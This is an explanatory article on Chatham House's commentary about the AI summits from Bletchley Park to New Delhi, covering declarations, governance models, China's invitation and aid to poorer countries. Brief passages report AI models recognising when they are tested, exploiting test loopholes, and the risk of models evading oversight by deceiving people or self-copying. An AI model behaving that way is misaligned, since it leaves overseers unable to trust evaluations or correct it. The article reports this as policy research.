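# Chatham House on the AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

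## Chatham House and the four summits

Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is an independent policy institute in London. Many people know it only for the Chatham House Rule, which lets people at a meeting use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Since 2023 its staff and guests have commented on a series of international summits on artificial intelligence, where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss what the technology may do and who should control it. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The next three were in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.

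None of the agreements governments made at the four summits is legally binding. The summits produced several declarations, an international scientific report on AI risk, a few government testing institutes and a list of promises from AI companies. Chatham House's output on the summits is small, consisting of some short articles, public discussions and podcasts. Two longer research papers on AI governance provide background.

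### The institute and its authors

The research directory Altiorem lists six thematic and seven regional programmes at Chatham House. UK in the World is one of the regional programmes. Its director, Olivia O'Sullivan, approached Bletchley as a matter of British foreign policy. In *AI Safety Summit*, an article for the institute's magazine *The World Today*, O'Sullivan (2023) wanted Britain to use the meeting to take on a problem-solving role.

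The Digital Society Programme, still called the Digital Society Initiative in June 2024, has followed the subject longest. Its director, Alex Krasodomski, discussed both Bletchley and Paris on the institute's podcast, edited one of the research papers and co-wrote the other. The programme also sent people to New Delhi.

The International Security Programme published on AI governance before the first summit. In *AI governance must balance creativity with sensitivity*, Yasmin Afina (2023), a researcher now at the UN's disarmament research institute, called for rules that spread the benefits of AI beyond a privileged few. Three weeks later, in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and the programme's director at the time, Patricia Lewis (2023), rejected the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, as a model for governing AI.

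At a Chatham House panel a week before Bletchley, O'Sullivan acknowledged that the institute is not a technological research centre, but said "we see technology as fundamentally geopolitical". Its authors know how agencies, treaties and alliances work, but they mostly rely on other people to tell them what an AI model can or cannot do.

### Whose opinion each piece gives

Chatham House takes no position of its own on policy. Under *Our editorial standards*, authors are responsible for their own opinions, and the institute keeps editorial control whoever pays for the work. However, its expert comment on New Delhi, *Do AI summits work?* (2026), uses the phrase "Chatham House has argued" for an argument made by some of its authors.

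An expert comment is a short opinion article that takes three or four minutes to read and gives its authors' quick view of the news. Editors check it, but Chatham House promises peer review only for its longer papers and reports. It published two comments in the week before the Bletchley summit. *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) is about what a summit could achieve without producing a rulebook, and *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) makes a case for inviting China, with caution.

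Panels reflect the institute's own thinking less closely, because guests do most of the talking. O'Sullivan's five guests in October 2023 were the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the BBC's technology editor, a Google policy director, and the heads of the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, two British research bodies. When Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute called the summit's focus "a bit too narrow", she was giving her own organisation's view. These panels suspend the Chatham House Rule, so remarks can be attributed. Krasodomski reminded the audience at a 2025 Chatham House event that they were, "contrary to being at Chatham House, on the record today". Some events also have partners with a stake in the outcome. At a 2023 Chatham House discussion of the British plans, the technology secretary, Chloe Smith, thanked Chatham House, Microsoft and the Tony Blair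 Institute for holding it.

Chatham House's weekly podcast, *Independent Thinking*, features both staff and outside guests. In the episode *Can world leaders regulate AI before it's too late?* (2023), released the day after the Bletchley summit closed, O'Sullivan and Krasodomski talked with Lucy Fisher of the *Financial Times*. In *After Paris* (2025), Krasodomski was the only staff researcher among three guests; the others were a business school professor and a member of the House of Lords.

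Research papers carry the most weight, since reviewers inside and outside the institute read them before publication. *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) contains nine essays, including one on a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory modelled on the European particle physics centre. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that fast progress towards global rules may become politically possible only after a crisis. Both papers cover AI governance in general, so the direct verdicts on the summits are mostly in the lighter formats, written or spoken within days of each event.

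### Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called the first summit to discuss frontier AI. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines this as general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes specialised systems whose capabilities could cause comparable harm.

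The Bletchley definition of frontier AI is relative to "today", which then meant November 2023. A model that counted as frontier AI at the summit can be ordinary two years later, so any rule that depends on the term needs updating as models improve.

The governments said danger could come from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Misuse would include a person using a model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A failure of control would be a model acting in ways its makers did not intend. The governments saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the models' most significant capabilities.

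The governments put much of the burden on the companies. They say developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems", through testing, evaluations and other measures. But they only "encourage" developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities, with no deadline, penalty or inspector.

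Before discussing frontier AI in the declaration, the governments listed fairness, bias, privacy, transparency, accountability and human rights, noted the risk of deceptive content, and called all of these issues "critically important". They pointed to AI already in use in housing, employment, education, health and justice. But the agenda at the end of the text, which is to build a shared scientific understanding and develop risk-based national policies, is for frontier AI. The governments looked mainly to existing international bodies to address the other harms.

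About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the Bletchley Park summit, according to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) by the UK government, the host. The official list under the summit's declaration includes the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

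On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU went further. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they and the leading AI companies set out a plan for governments to help test new models, including before release. China was not in this group. Britain had announced a testing body, the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), a week earlier, and the United States announced one too. The countries at Bletchley also backed a scientific assessment of frontier AI led by Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report.

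Participants discussed several stronger ideas but did not agree on them. Some wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law. Others suggested that governments might in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, or test models during training instead of afterward. The British summary left these ideas for the summits in South Korea and France.

### Seoul, 21–22 May 2024

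South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an account from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, calls it a "mini summit". Leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met in person on the second. According to CSIS, China was invited only to the ministers' meeting, as it had been at Bletchley.

The governments produced two main texts with different signatories. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both in full. The ten countries that had backed the testing plan at Bletchley signed the leaders' declaration, along with the EU. They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals. In an annex, they promised to build a network of public bodies working on AI safety. Japan, South Korea and Canada had by then announced their own institutes.

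Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed the Bletchley declaration but did not sign this one, while Mexico and New Zealand joined for the first time. The ministers were more specific than their leaders about which capabilities could make a model a severe risk. They named giving real help to someone making chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France.

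A UK government press release from the first day announced that 16 companies had agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, and to publish their methods for judging those risks. One of the companies was Zhipu.ai of China, although the Chinese state signed neither of the governments' texts in Seoul. Britain has kept the list of companies open on its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, which brought the total to 20.

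### Paris, 10–11 February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* described the change of name as a shift from safety towards the adoption of AI. French officials had told CSIS the previous spring that safety would be one of five topics.

The third summit's closing text was a "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", which tied AI to the UN's development goals. The United States and Britain, which had started the summit series, refused to sign. Accounts from that week put the number of signatories at 60 but differ on what they were. The Chatham House podcast description refers to countries, while Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, refers to "actors", which could include international organisations.

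### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series hosted by a country in the Global South. It opened on 16 February, but sources differ on when it closed. Keating (2026), writing during the event in *King's academics share priorities for global AI summit in India*, gave the closing date as 20 February, while *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, a review by the AI policy institute IAPS, gives the 21st. IAPS reported that attendees included delegates from over 100 countries, more than 20 heads of state, and the chief executives of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Indian officials expected 250,000 visitors, but that figure included a trade exhibition, so it isn't comparable with the 150 people at Bletchley.

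By 23 February, 89 countries and organisations had endorsed the summit's declaration, according to *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026), a commentary by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. The commentary found the declaration's seven pillars broad and generic. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* took the United States' endorsement as a hint that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance of AI.

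The summit texts carried 29 names at Bletchley, 28 on the longer of Seoul's two government lists, about 60 in Paris and 89 in New Delhi. These totals are not directly comparable, because the Bletchley and Seoul figures count states and the EU, the New Delhi figure counts both states and organisations, and the signatories agreed to different things.

| Summit | Host | Main texts and who agreed to them | Chatham House material |
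|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | UK | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU. Testing plan: 10 countries, the EU and leading AI companies | Before: Afina and Lewis; O'Sullivan; Chatham House comment, 26 October; Chatham House comment, 30 October; Chatham House panel. After: Chatham House podcast, 3 November |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and UK | Leaders' declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministerial statement: 27 countries and the EU. Safety commitments: 16 companies, later 20 | Krasodomski and colleagues, June 2024, on AI governance in general |
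| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: about 60 signatories, without the US and UK | Chatham House podcast, 14 February |
| New Delhi, from 16 February 2026 | India | Declaration: 89 countries and organisations, including the US | Chatham House comment, 18 February; Wilkinson and colleagues, March 2026, on AI governance in general |

Switzerland appears to be the next host. In *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, an opinion article looking back on the series, Nadesalingam mentions in passing that he expects the summit to reach Switzerland "next year", probably 2027, but gives no city or month.

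## Bletchley: frontier risks or present harms

Four months before the Bletchley summit, Afina and Lewis argued that comparing AI's danger to that of nuclear war was misleading and that an international AI agency like the IAEA would not work. Some industry leaders and scientists had made the comparison in May 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had both proposed such an agency.

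### The case against an IAEA for AI

Their objection was partly about evidence. The danger of nuclear weapons was clear after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and fear of nuclear war was a main reason for founding the IAEA in 1957. For AI, Afina and Lewis saw "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk". They didn't rule the risk out and wanted researchers to examine it step by step. But they believed that hypothetical disasters were drawing attention away from harms that researchers had already documented, especially to ethnic minorities, people in developing countries and other vulnerable groups. They offered no evidence of this shift in attention, and such a claim is hard to test.

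The other part was technical. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials, such as plutonium or uranium enriched above 90%, so controlling the materials means controlling the weapons. These materials have distinctive signatures, and IAEA inspectors can find tiny traces of them on a routine visit. AI is mostly software with a huge range of ordinary uses, and it leaves no such trace. Afina and Lewis thought it would be difficult or impossible to contain, especially as developers released open-source models. They still called the IAEA's own record extraordinarily successful, apart from Iraq in the late 1980s and, later, North Korea.

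They suggested the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a medicine can go on sale, as a better model. A similar regulator for AI could make companies release products in stages, submit to audits and assess indirect as well as direct risks. They also pointed to the EU's reference laboratory for genetically modified food, and to the rules on human gene editing and embryo research. They wanted an international body, inspired by the IPCC, to give governments broad and reliable data. It could be new or grow out of an existing agency such as the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises its rules at a world conference.

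Of the two main suggestions, an agency like the FDA can keep a product off the market, while a body like the IPCC can only inform the governments that might do so.

### Whether anyone can track the computing

Afina and Lewis acknowledged that training an AI model can take supercomputers and a lot of money, but they gave more weight to how widely people use the finished product, while Bengio focused on training. When a student at the October 2023 Chatham House panel asked whether governments could monitor computing power, Bengio called this one of the most important rules they could adopt. He said that only about three companies in the world could make the necessary chips, and fewer than a handful could train the largest models. A government could require companies to register those models, and could withdraw permission if one proved unsafe. It could also delay a purchase of, say, 20,000 graphics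 processors, the chips used for training, until officials had looked into it.

Many researchers have since moved in the same direction. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual criticisms of an "IAEA for AI" are close to those of Afina and Lewis: software is hard to monitor, private companies do much of the work, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Several researchers propose controlling chips instead, because they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. One of them, Baker, argued in 2023 that checking compliance might become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already solved, provided governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods in advance.

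Hatz also sets out limits to the comparison with uranium. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect. And once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), other people can use the model without repeating the training, which has no close nuclear equivalent.

A government could thus use chip tracking to learn who is able to train a very large model, but tracking does little about a model already in circulation. Newer training methods also complicate tracking. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of the assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley, found that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training and from extra computing while it runs (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A rule based only on the size of the initial training run would miss some of these improvements.

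### Modest hopes for the summit

At a Chatham House event a few months before the summit, the institute's director, Bronwen Maddox, asked three speakers whether governments should create a new agency. Maddox was openly wary of inventing new agencies, but Microsoft president Brad Smith, former prime minister Tony Blair and technology entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox all said yes. Lane Fox suggested that it might need to exist for only five years, until governments had the skills themselves.

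Smith had discussed the IAEA idea with Altman but preferred the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, as a model. Smith told the Chatham House audience that shared safety rules let aircraft fly between 192 countries, whereas ten different national safety processes for AI would slow innovation and cause mistakes. Smith also wanted licences for some powerful models and for AI that controls critical infrastructure. Microsoft, a partner in the event, would need those licences itself, though a single set of rules also suits a company that sells everywhere. Blair expected little from the summit itself and thought it would do well if it showed politicians how big the problem was.

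The Chatham House comment of 26 October was similarly cautious. Its author is unconfirmed but may be O'Sullivan. *Three foreign policy priorities for the next UK government* (2024), a Chatham House paper by O'Sullivan and Maddox, repeats almost word for word the comment's phrase about Britain's place between "the two influential AI poles of the US and China" and the regulatory force of the EU.

The writer reported two views of frontier risk without choosing between them. Sceptics complained that those warning of disasters had not explained how these would happen, and were drawing attention away from jobs and discrimination. Others saw a chance to get the major powers and leading companies to slow down and coordinate despite their disagreements. The second view rests only on the fact that a few companies were building very powerful systems that most governments knew little about, so it doesn't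 require proof that a catastrophe is likely.

The writer then went through four models for governing AI:

- **The IAEA** monitors access to the materials needed for nuclear power. Critics think that system is already under strain, and AI's ingredients are less specific than uranium.
- **ICAO** checks whether each country's own rules meet international standards. For AI, a small group of countries could agree on minimum standards and then restrict trade in AI with everyone else.
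- **A UN working group on information technology and cybersecurity** meets regularly. It has pushed governments to learn about the subject and to say publicly what they regard as responsible behaviour.
- **The IPCC** is slow and has no binding powers, but a similar body could tell governments how fast AI is developing and how large the risks are.

The writer named three trade-offs: including everyone or moving quickly, staying flexible or being specific about the risks, and winning broad support or having real powers of enforcement. The ICAO route could start fast and is backed by trade restrictions, but it would shut out the countries that had no part in writing the standards. A body like the IPCC can include almost every country because it places no obligations on them.

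The comment set correspondingly modest tests for the summit and the new AI Safety Institute. They would succeed if they built a shared understanding of the major risks, offered ways to fill gaps in governments' knowledge, and started a process that gave the Global South a proper place. Another test was whether the momentum would last, for example if another country agreed to host the next summit. South Korea and France soon agreed to host summits.

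### The panel's argument about scope

At the October panel, Bengio described a broad range of frontier risks. He said models might soon program better than the best humans, which would help people who attack computer systems, and that existing models already made it easy to design toxic chemicals. He also feared for democracy, financial systems and the job market. The underlying technical problem was that nobody knew how to build an AI system that would reliably behave as intended. Meanwhile, companies were racing to build more powerful ones.

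Bennett thought Bengio had made a good case, but found the summit's focus "a bit too narrow". Algorithms already shaped people's everyday lives, Bennett argued, and British regulators probably couldn't police them. Governments knew how to fix that and should get on with it. Before the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for a broad definition of "AI safety" that would include self-driving car crashes and discrimination in sorting job applications. Bennett compared AI to cars, where people want rules on emissions, seatbelts and parking as well as rules to prevent crashes.

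Zoe Kleinman of the BBC had more everyday examples. A 14-year-old's school believed that ChatGPT had written his essay, and he had to somehow prove that it had not. Kleinman had also watched Microsoft's Copilot make a slide presentation in 43 seconds, and wondered what would happen to people who made them for a living. Jean Innes of the Alan Turing Institute added the risk that people might worry too much to use the technology at all. Innes saw no need to choose between the other risks, and reported that when researchers surveyed about 4,000 people in Britain on what would help them trust AI, the top answers were laws to make it safe and a human to appeal to.

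Katie O'Donovan of Google saw arguments on both sides about the summit's scope. Her main disagreement with Bennett was over British regulators, which she thought were already dealing with the wider risks and Bennett believed lacked the staff and skills. If the regulators were coping, a summit about frontier AI did little harm to that work, but if Bennett was right, it took up months of ministers' attention that the wider risks needed. Neither gave figures on what the regulators could do.

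An academic in the audience asked about companies' influence and mentioned criticism that the term "frontier AI" served their interests. Kleinman replied that companies lobby constantly to shape any rules that will affect them. Rules can even help them avoid blame, since they can say afterwards that they did everything required. Kleinman still wanted them involved because they knew what they were building. Bengio suggested stronger legal liability to scare companies into spending more on safety.

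The panellists agreed more about remedies than about which risks to put first. Bennett said she and Bengio would probably want many of the same outcomes. Bengio conceded that frontier risks were "only part of the picture". Like Afina and Lewis, he wanted regulators with powers similar to the FDA's and a scientific body similar to the IPCC. Bengio and Bennett both thought the world was bad at measuring harm from AI. When a Red Cross adviser asked whether anyone could currently track it, Bengio answered "a big no", at least for tracking whether AI systems follow human values. Bennett wanted common ways to evaluate systems before release and to monitor them afterwards.

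### Verdicts after the summit

The episode of Chatham House's *Independent Thinking* (2023) on the summit has no transcript, and its short description gives no verdict.

In a May 2024 paper for Chatham House, O'Sullivan and Maddox wrote that the Bletchley summit drew fewer world leaders than Britain had wanted and was "arguably dominated by Big Tech". They still counted it as an achievement because the United States and China had accepted shared language on the risks. They were judging British diplomacy, and did not discuss in that passage whether frontier risk had been the right subject. Bennett's complaint had meanwhile shifted from scope to enforcement. PoliticsHome (2024) quoted her as saying that effective governance "must be backed by legislation".

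How much understanding the participants shared is open to doubt. The UK government, as chair, wrote of "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a reflection on the summit from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, describes a polite but fundamental disagreement among three camps, one of which feared human extinction. It ranks the lack of consensus about the problem as the most important challenge. Both accounts can be right, since governments can sign a statement about catastrophic harm without agreeing on how likely such harm is.

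### The two tests in 2026

The best evidence on shared understanding is the International AI Safety Report. Carnegie Endowment (2023) had suggested that Bengio's panel could be a first step towards a permanent scientific organisation. By February 2026 the panel had produced a second full edition, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The writer of the October comment had imagined a similar expert-led body, but suggested that the AI Safety Institute might be its precursor. Instead, the Institute shares the report's secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

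Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated members of the report's advisory panel, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States is not on the list, though American academics helped write the report and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Scientists from many countries now have a common account of the risks, but their governments haven't committed to it.

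The second test, whether governments are better informed, has a similar result. A minister in any country can now read a free summary of the research, and 12 companies published or updated their plans for managing frontier risks in 2025. Britain's Institute has outlasted the government that created it. None of this shows how much ministers have learned or whether they have acted on it. Testing has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. They add that developers have reasons to withhold important information.

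The evidence that Afina and Lewis found lacking in 2023 now exists for some risks but not others. It is strongest for cyberattacks. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups were using general-purpose AI in their operations. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop biological weapons. That is a reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence than a novice succeeding, and Bengio and colleagues could not say how much practical obstacles still hinder such attempts.

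They judged that the systems of the time could not yet escape human control, though the relevant abilities were improving. Their evidence on such future risks comes from theory, modelling and laboratory experiments. They used only evidence published before December 2025, so their judgement doesn't cover models released since then.

Afina and Lewis could therefore still say that nobody has directly observed an existential risk from AI, but they could no longer describe concern about powerful models as mostly hypothetical. Their standard of proof is also a problem, because the nuclear evidence they contrasted with AI came from the destruction of two cities. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed. Afina and Lewis had warned that moving too fast to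 control AI could do harm, but said little about the danger of waiting.

The 2026 edition covers only some present harms. It includes scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images made with AI, which are well documented, although nobody has good figures on how common they are. On jobs, which worried Kleinman, it found no effect on total employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. It omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio explained that careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and that a separate UN scientific panel would look at the wider effects. This leaves discrimination, one of the harms that Bennett's institute had wanted on the Bletchley agenda, largely to that panel.

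## Who was invited: China and the Global South

In 2023 American companies built most frontier AI, Chinese companies were trying to catch up, and most other countries had no part in building it. Britain had to decide whether to invite China, a rival power, to the Bletchley summit, and how much say to give countries that would mainly use AI built elsewhere. Chatham House published a comment on China two days before the summit, and one on poorer countries during the Seoul summit in May 2024.

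Neither article has a confirmed author. Joyce Hakmeh, then deputy director of the International Security Programme, may have written the one on China, since she has chaired a semi-official dialogue between Britain and China on technology, but her Chatham House profile does not mention it.

### The argument for inviting China

The Chatham House comment of 30 October 2023 begins with opposition in Rishi Sunak's own party to inviting China. Former prime minister Liz Truss had written to ask him to reconsider the invitation and work with allies instead of "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". Sunak answered that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

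The writer then showed that Truss's worry closely matched the British government's own warnings. In its 2023 review of foreign and security policy, the government had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge". In its cyber strategy, it expected China's technical development to affect British cyber security more than anything else in the coming years. Ministers had kept the Chinese company Huawei out of the country's 5G network, and Britain and its allies had blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers in 2021.

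The United States had just tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, which made the invitation more awkward, as many people expected Britain to stay close to American policy. The limits also gave China a reason to stay away, and the writer thought it might withdraw at the last minute, though it had accepted. The day after the American announcement, Xi Jinping presented a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for countries to cooperate and opposed coercive measures by any one of them.

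The writer still thought Britain was right to invite China, for several reasons. China was one of the most capable AI countries, had written detailed rules on the technology, and already used AI tools that showed some of the risks. The same British review that called China a challenge also allowed for "open, constructive and predictable relations". Britain probably also wanted China in a planned international research body. Several G7 leaders were expected to miss the summit, so a Chinese delegation would give it more weight.

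The last two reasons are more about Britain's standing than about AI risk. The writer advised Britain to "play the long game" by persuading sceptics at home and abroad, and to be cautious about the risks of dealing with China, but did not say which discussions might be risky or what Britain should ask China to agree to.

A year later, Singer (2024) was more specific in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. Singer wanted British officials to check whether each technical exchange could improve China's AI. The subjects Singer considered safer included emergency arrangements between national safety authorities and research into how to check developers' own safety tests.

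At the October 2023 Chatham House panel, Zoe Kleinman said it would be "mad to leave China out". She was more worried that China would not come, leaving "a cosy room full of US Big Tech mates". She would also have invited Russia and North Korea, though she knew it wouldn't happen. She wanted to know what those countries were doing, but admitted that they were unlikely to say.

Yoshua Bengio wanted more countries involved for a different reason. If one country controlled the most powerful AI, he said, a change of government there could put everyone at risk. He gave the example of a populist government in the United States using AI for its own political or military benefit. He also expected a larger group to agree more easily on some principles, such as using AI only for peaceful purposes or defence.

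### What China did at the summits

Before the Bletchley summit, Chinese state media objected to the terms of China's invitation. In September 2023, British officials were talking about China attending "in some capacity". China Daily (2023) called it "ludicrous" for a Chinese delegation to wait on the sidelines for decisions by "like-minded" countries, and blamed American pressure.

China attended and signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, when its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, shared a stage with the American commerce secretary. But China was not in the smaller group that agreed the testing plan on the second day, which was close to what the newspaper had complained about.

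Henshall (2023) collected reactions that week for *Time* in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, heard two signs of tension in Wu's speech. Wu defended the open release of AI models, which benefits China, and said all nations had the right to develop and use AI, an apparent reference to the chip controls. Drexel thought anyone who saw the two powers coming together would "miss the forest for the trees". American diplomats had told him that China often puts its wider rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change. He also suggested that talking about safety might give China time to catch up.

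Robert Trager of Oxford University disagreed, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union had worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while on bad terms. The comparison supports talking to China, but the Bletchley Declaration has no inspectors, unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, but in Paris it signed the closing statement that the United States and Britain refused to sign. All three countries signed in New Delhi, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India.

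The Seoul ministers' statement is the only text that China apparently could have signed but did not. It was unusually specific about dangerous capabilities, which might suggest that China prefers general language, though one case is weak evidence and China's reasons are unclear.

*The UK AI Safety Summit* (Tasioulas, Thomaz and colleagues, 2024), a set of reactions from Oxford, quotes a researcher who thought China's presence was perhaps Bletchley's biggest achievement. Singer also called the invitation "ultimately correct". By October 2024 Chinese leaders were repeatedly praising Bletchley, and the premier and foreign minister had called for measures to keep AI under human control. A major Communist Party plan had linked AI safety to national security.

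It is hard to know how much of this came from the summit, because the concern already existed. A week earlier, several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had co-written a call for tighter regulation of advanced AI. The invitation seems to have done Britain little harm, since China took no part in the testing plan. Drexel's doubt about whether China would accept real limits is unresolved, because nobody at the summits asked it to.

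Later Chatham House writing moved further from the American position. *What the UK must get right in its China strategy* advises Britain to be more independent in dealing with China and the United States, even if it has to differ significantly from the latter. It also recommends zero tolerance of Chinese influence operations in Britain. The 2023 comment had expected chip controls to hold back Chinese AI considerably, but a later comment, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

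### Aid, ownership and "digital self-determination"

At the October panel, Francine Bennett thought that somebody from Nigeria would have a very different view of AI's harms and benefits, and that the technological powers could not reach a stable agreement by themselves. The World Bank's *From the margins to the center* reports a later discussion that supports her. One view there was that AI safety in Africa may put less emphasis on frontier models than it does in the West.

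Jean Innes cited an international poll in which only about two in five people expected AI to benefit their communities over the next 20 years. People in countries that develop AI were much more optimistic. She also described how workers in other countries had looked at disturbing material so that chatbots could learn not to produce it. Katie O'Donovan of Google agreed that many countries should discuss principles and assess risks, but for products and their use, she wanted people to think carefully about who had the expertise and resources. That would leave many practical decisions with companies like Google.

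Chatham House's *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart* (2024) looked at the question through foreign aid. Britain had announced an £80 million programme on AI for development at Bletchley, and the writer wanted Seoul to build on it. The comment contrasted two ways of helping poorer countries with technology.

China mostly pays for infrastructure. Through its Digital Silk Road programme, it has helped countries obtain cheap cables, antennas, satellites and cloud computing, often from Huawei or ZTE. The total spending is unclear, but some research suggests that by 2017 China had provided more money for digital projects than all multilateral agencies and leading democracies combined. The equipment can raise productivity, but it can also leave a country dependent on Chinese companies and give China influence over that country's data rules.

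Britain has preferred to help markets grow, usually with private companies. In the early 2000s its aid department worked with Vodafone on sending money by phone, which led to M-Pesa in Kenya, Africa's most successful mobile money service. The writer also cites Rwanda, which in 2020 began a ten-year partnership with Babylon, a British digital health company, to deliver many of its primary health services. Babylon ran into financial trouble in 2023, and some basic services suffered.

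Rwanda's experience shows that the British approach can also create dependence. The writer acknowledged this and wanted aid to strengthen local AI work instead. Examples of such work include Lelapa AI, an African laboratory that employs local people and builds tools for African needs; the Mandla app, which teaches languages such as Zulu and Somali; and Ghana NLP, an open-source project that improves language data in West Africa.

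The writer therefore asked donors to move from consulting local people to "digital self-determination", which would give people more control over how technology, data and services are developed and used. The writer also suggested that partner countries might specialise in one area of AI, and that British policy could do more about the exploitation of workers who moderate offensive material. The writer credited Britain with already planning research laboratories at African universities.

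It leaves out who would control the money. A donor can consult people and then ignore them, so self-determination would presumably require local partners to be able to change or refuse a project. The Institute of Development Studies' *Beyond digital rights* describes a similar problem, in which even the most progressive donors mostly try to reduce the harm from AI systems and do little to change how people design them. A donor might pay to remove bias from a recruitment tool without asking whether anybody should use it. In the Brookings commentary *AI is not Africa's savior*, Okolo (2025) adds that enthusiasm for AI should not distract African governments from other development needs.

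### Did M-Pesa lift 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty?

The Seoul comment supports its case for the British approach by citing a 2016 study as finding that M-Pesa lifted 2% of Kenyan households out of extreme poverty between 2008 and 2016. *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, by the economists Suri and Jack, did estimate 2%, or 194,000 households, but its survey ran from 2008 to 2014.

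Suri and Jack also estimated the number of households leaving poverty rather than counting them. M-Pesa customers pay in and withdraw cash through local agents, so Suri and Jack measured the increase in agents within a kilometre of each household between 2008 and 2010, then compared households in the same area in 2014. Each extra agent was associated with a fall of about 0.7 percentage points in the chance of living on less than $1.25 a day, and about 1.5 points for households headed by women. They multiplied these estimates by the average increase in agents and scaled the result up to the whole country.

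The 2% is therefore an extrapolation from a fairly small sample. The survey began with 3,000 households and had data on 1,608 by 2014, because Suri and Jack had dropped Nairobi and lost 35% of the households elsewhere. They found no clear overall effect on the change in each household's spending, as opposed to its level in 2014, though households headed by women still gained. The paper also gives Kenya 5 million households, which would make 194,000 nearly 4% of the total rather than 2%.

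In *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* (2019), Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere rejected the finding. They objected that the study had no control group and that agents may have moved to places where people were already better off. They also thought Suri and Jack had ignored failed businesses, rising debt, and traders who lost customers to new M-Pesa users. They noted that two promoters of financial technology, one of them the Gates Foundation, had paid for the research.

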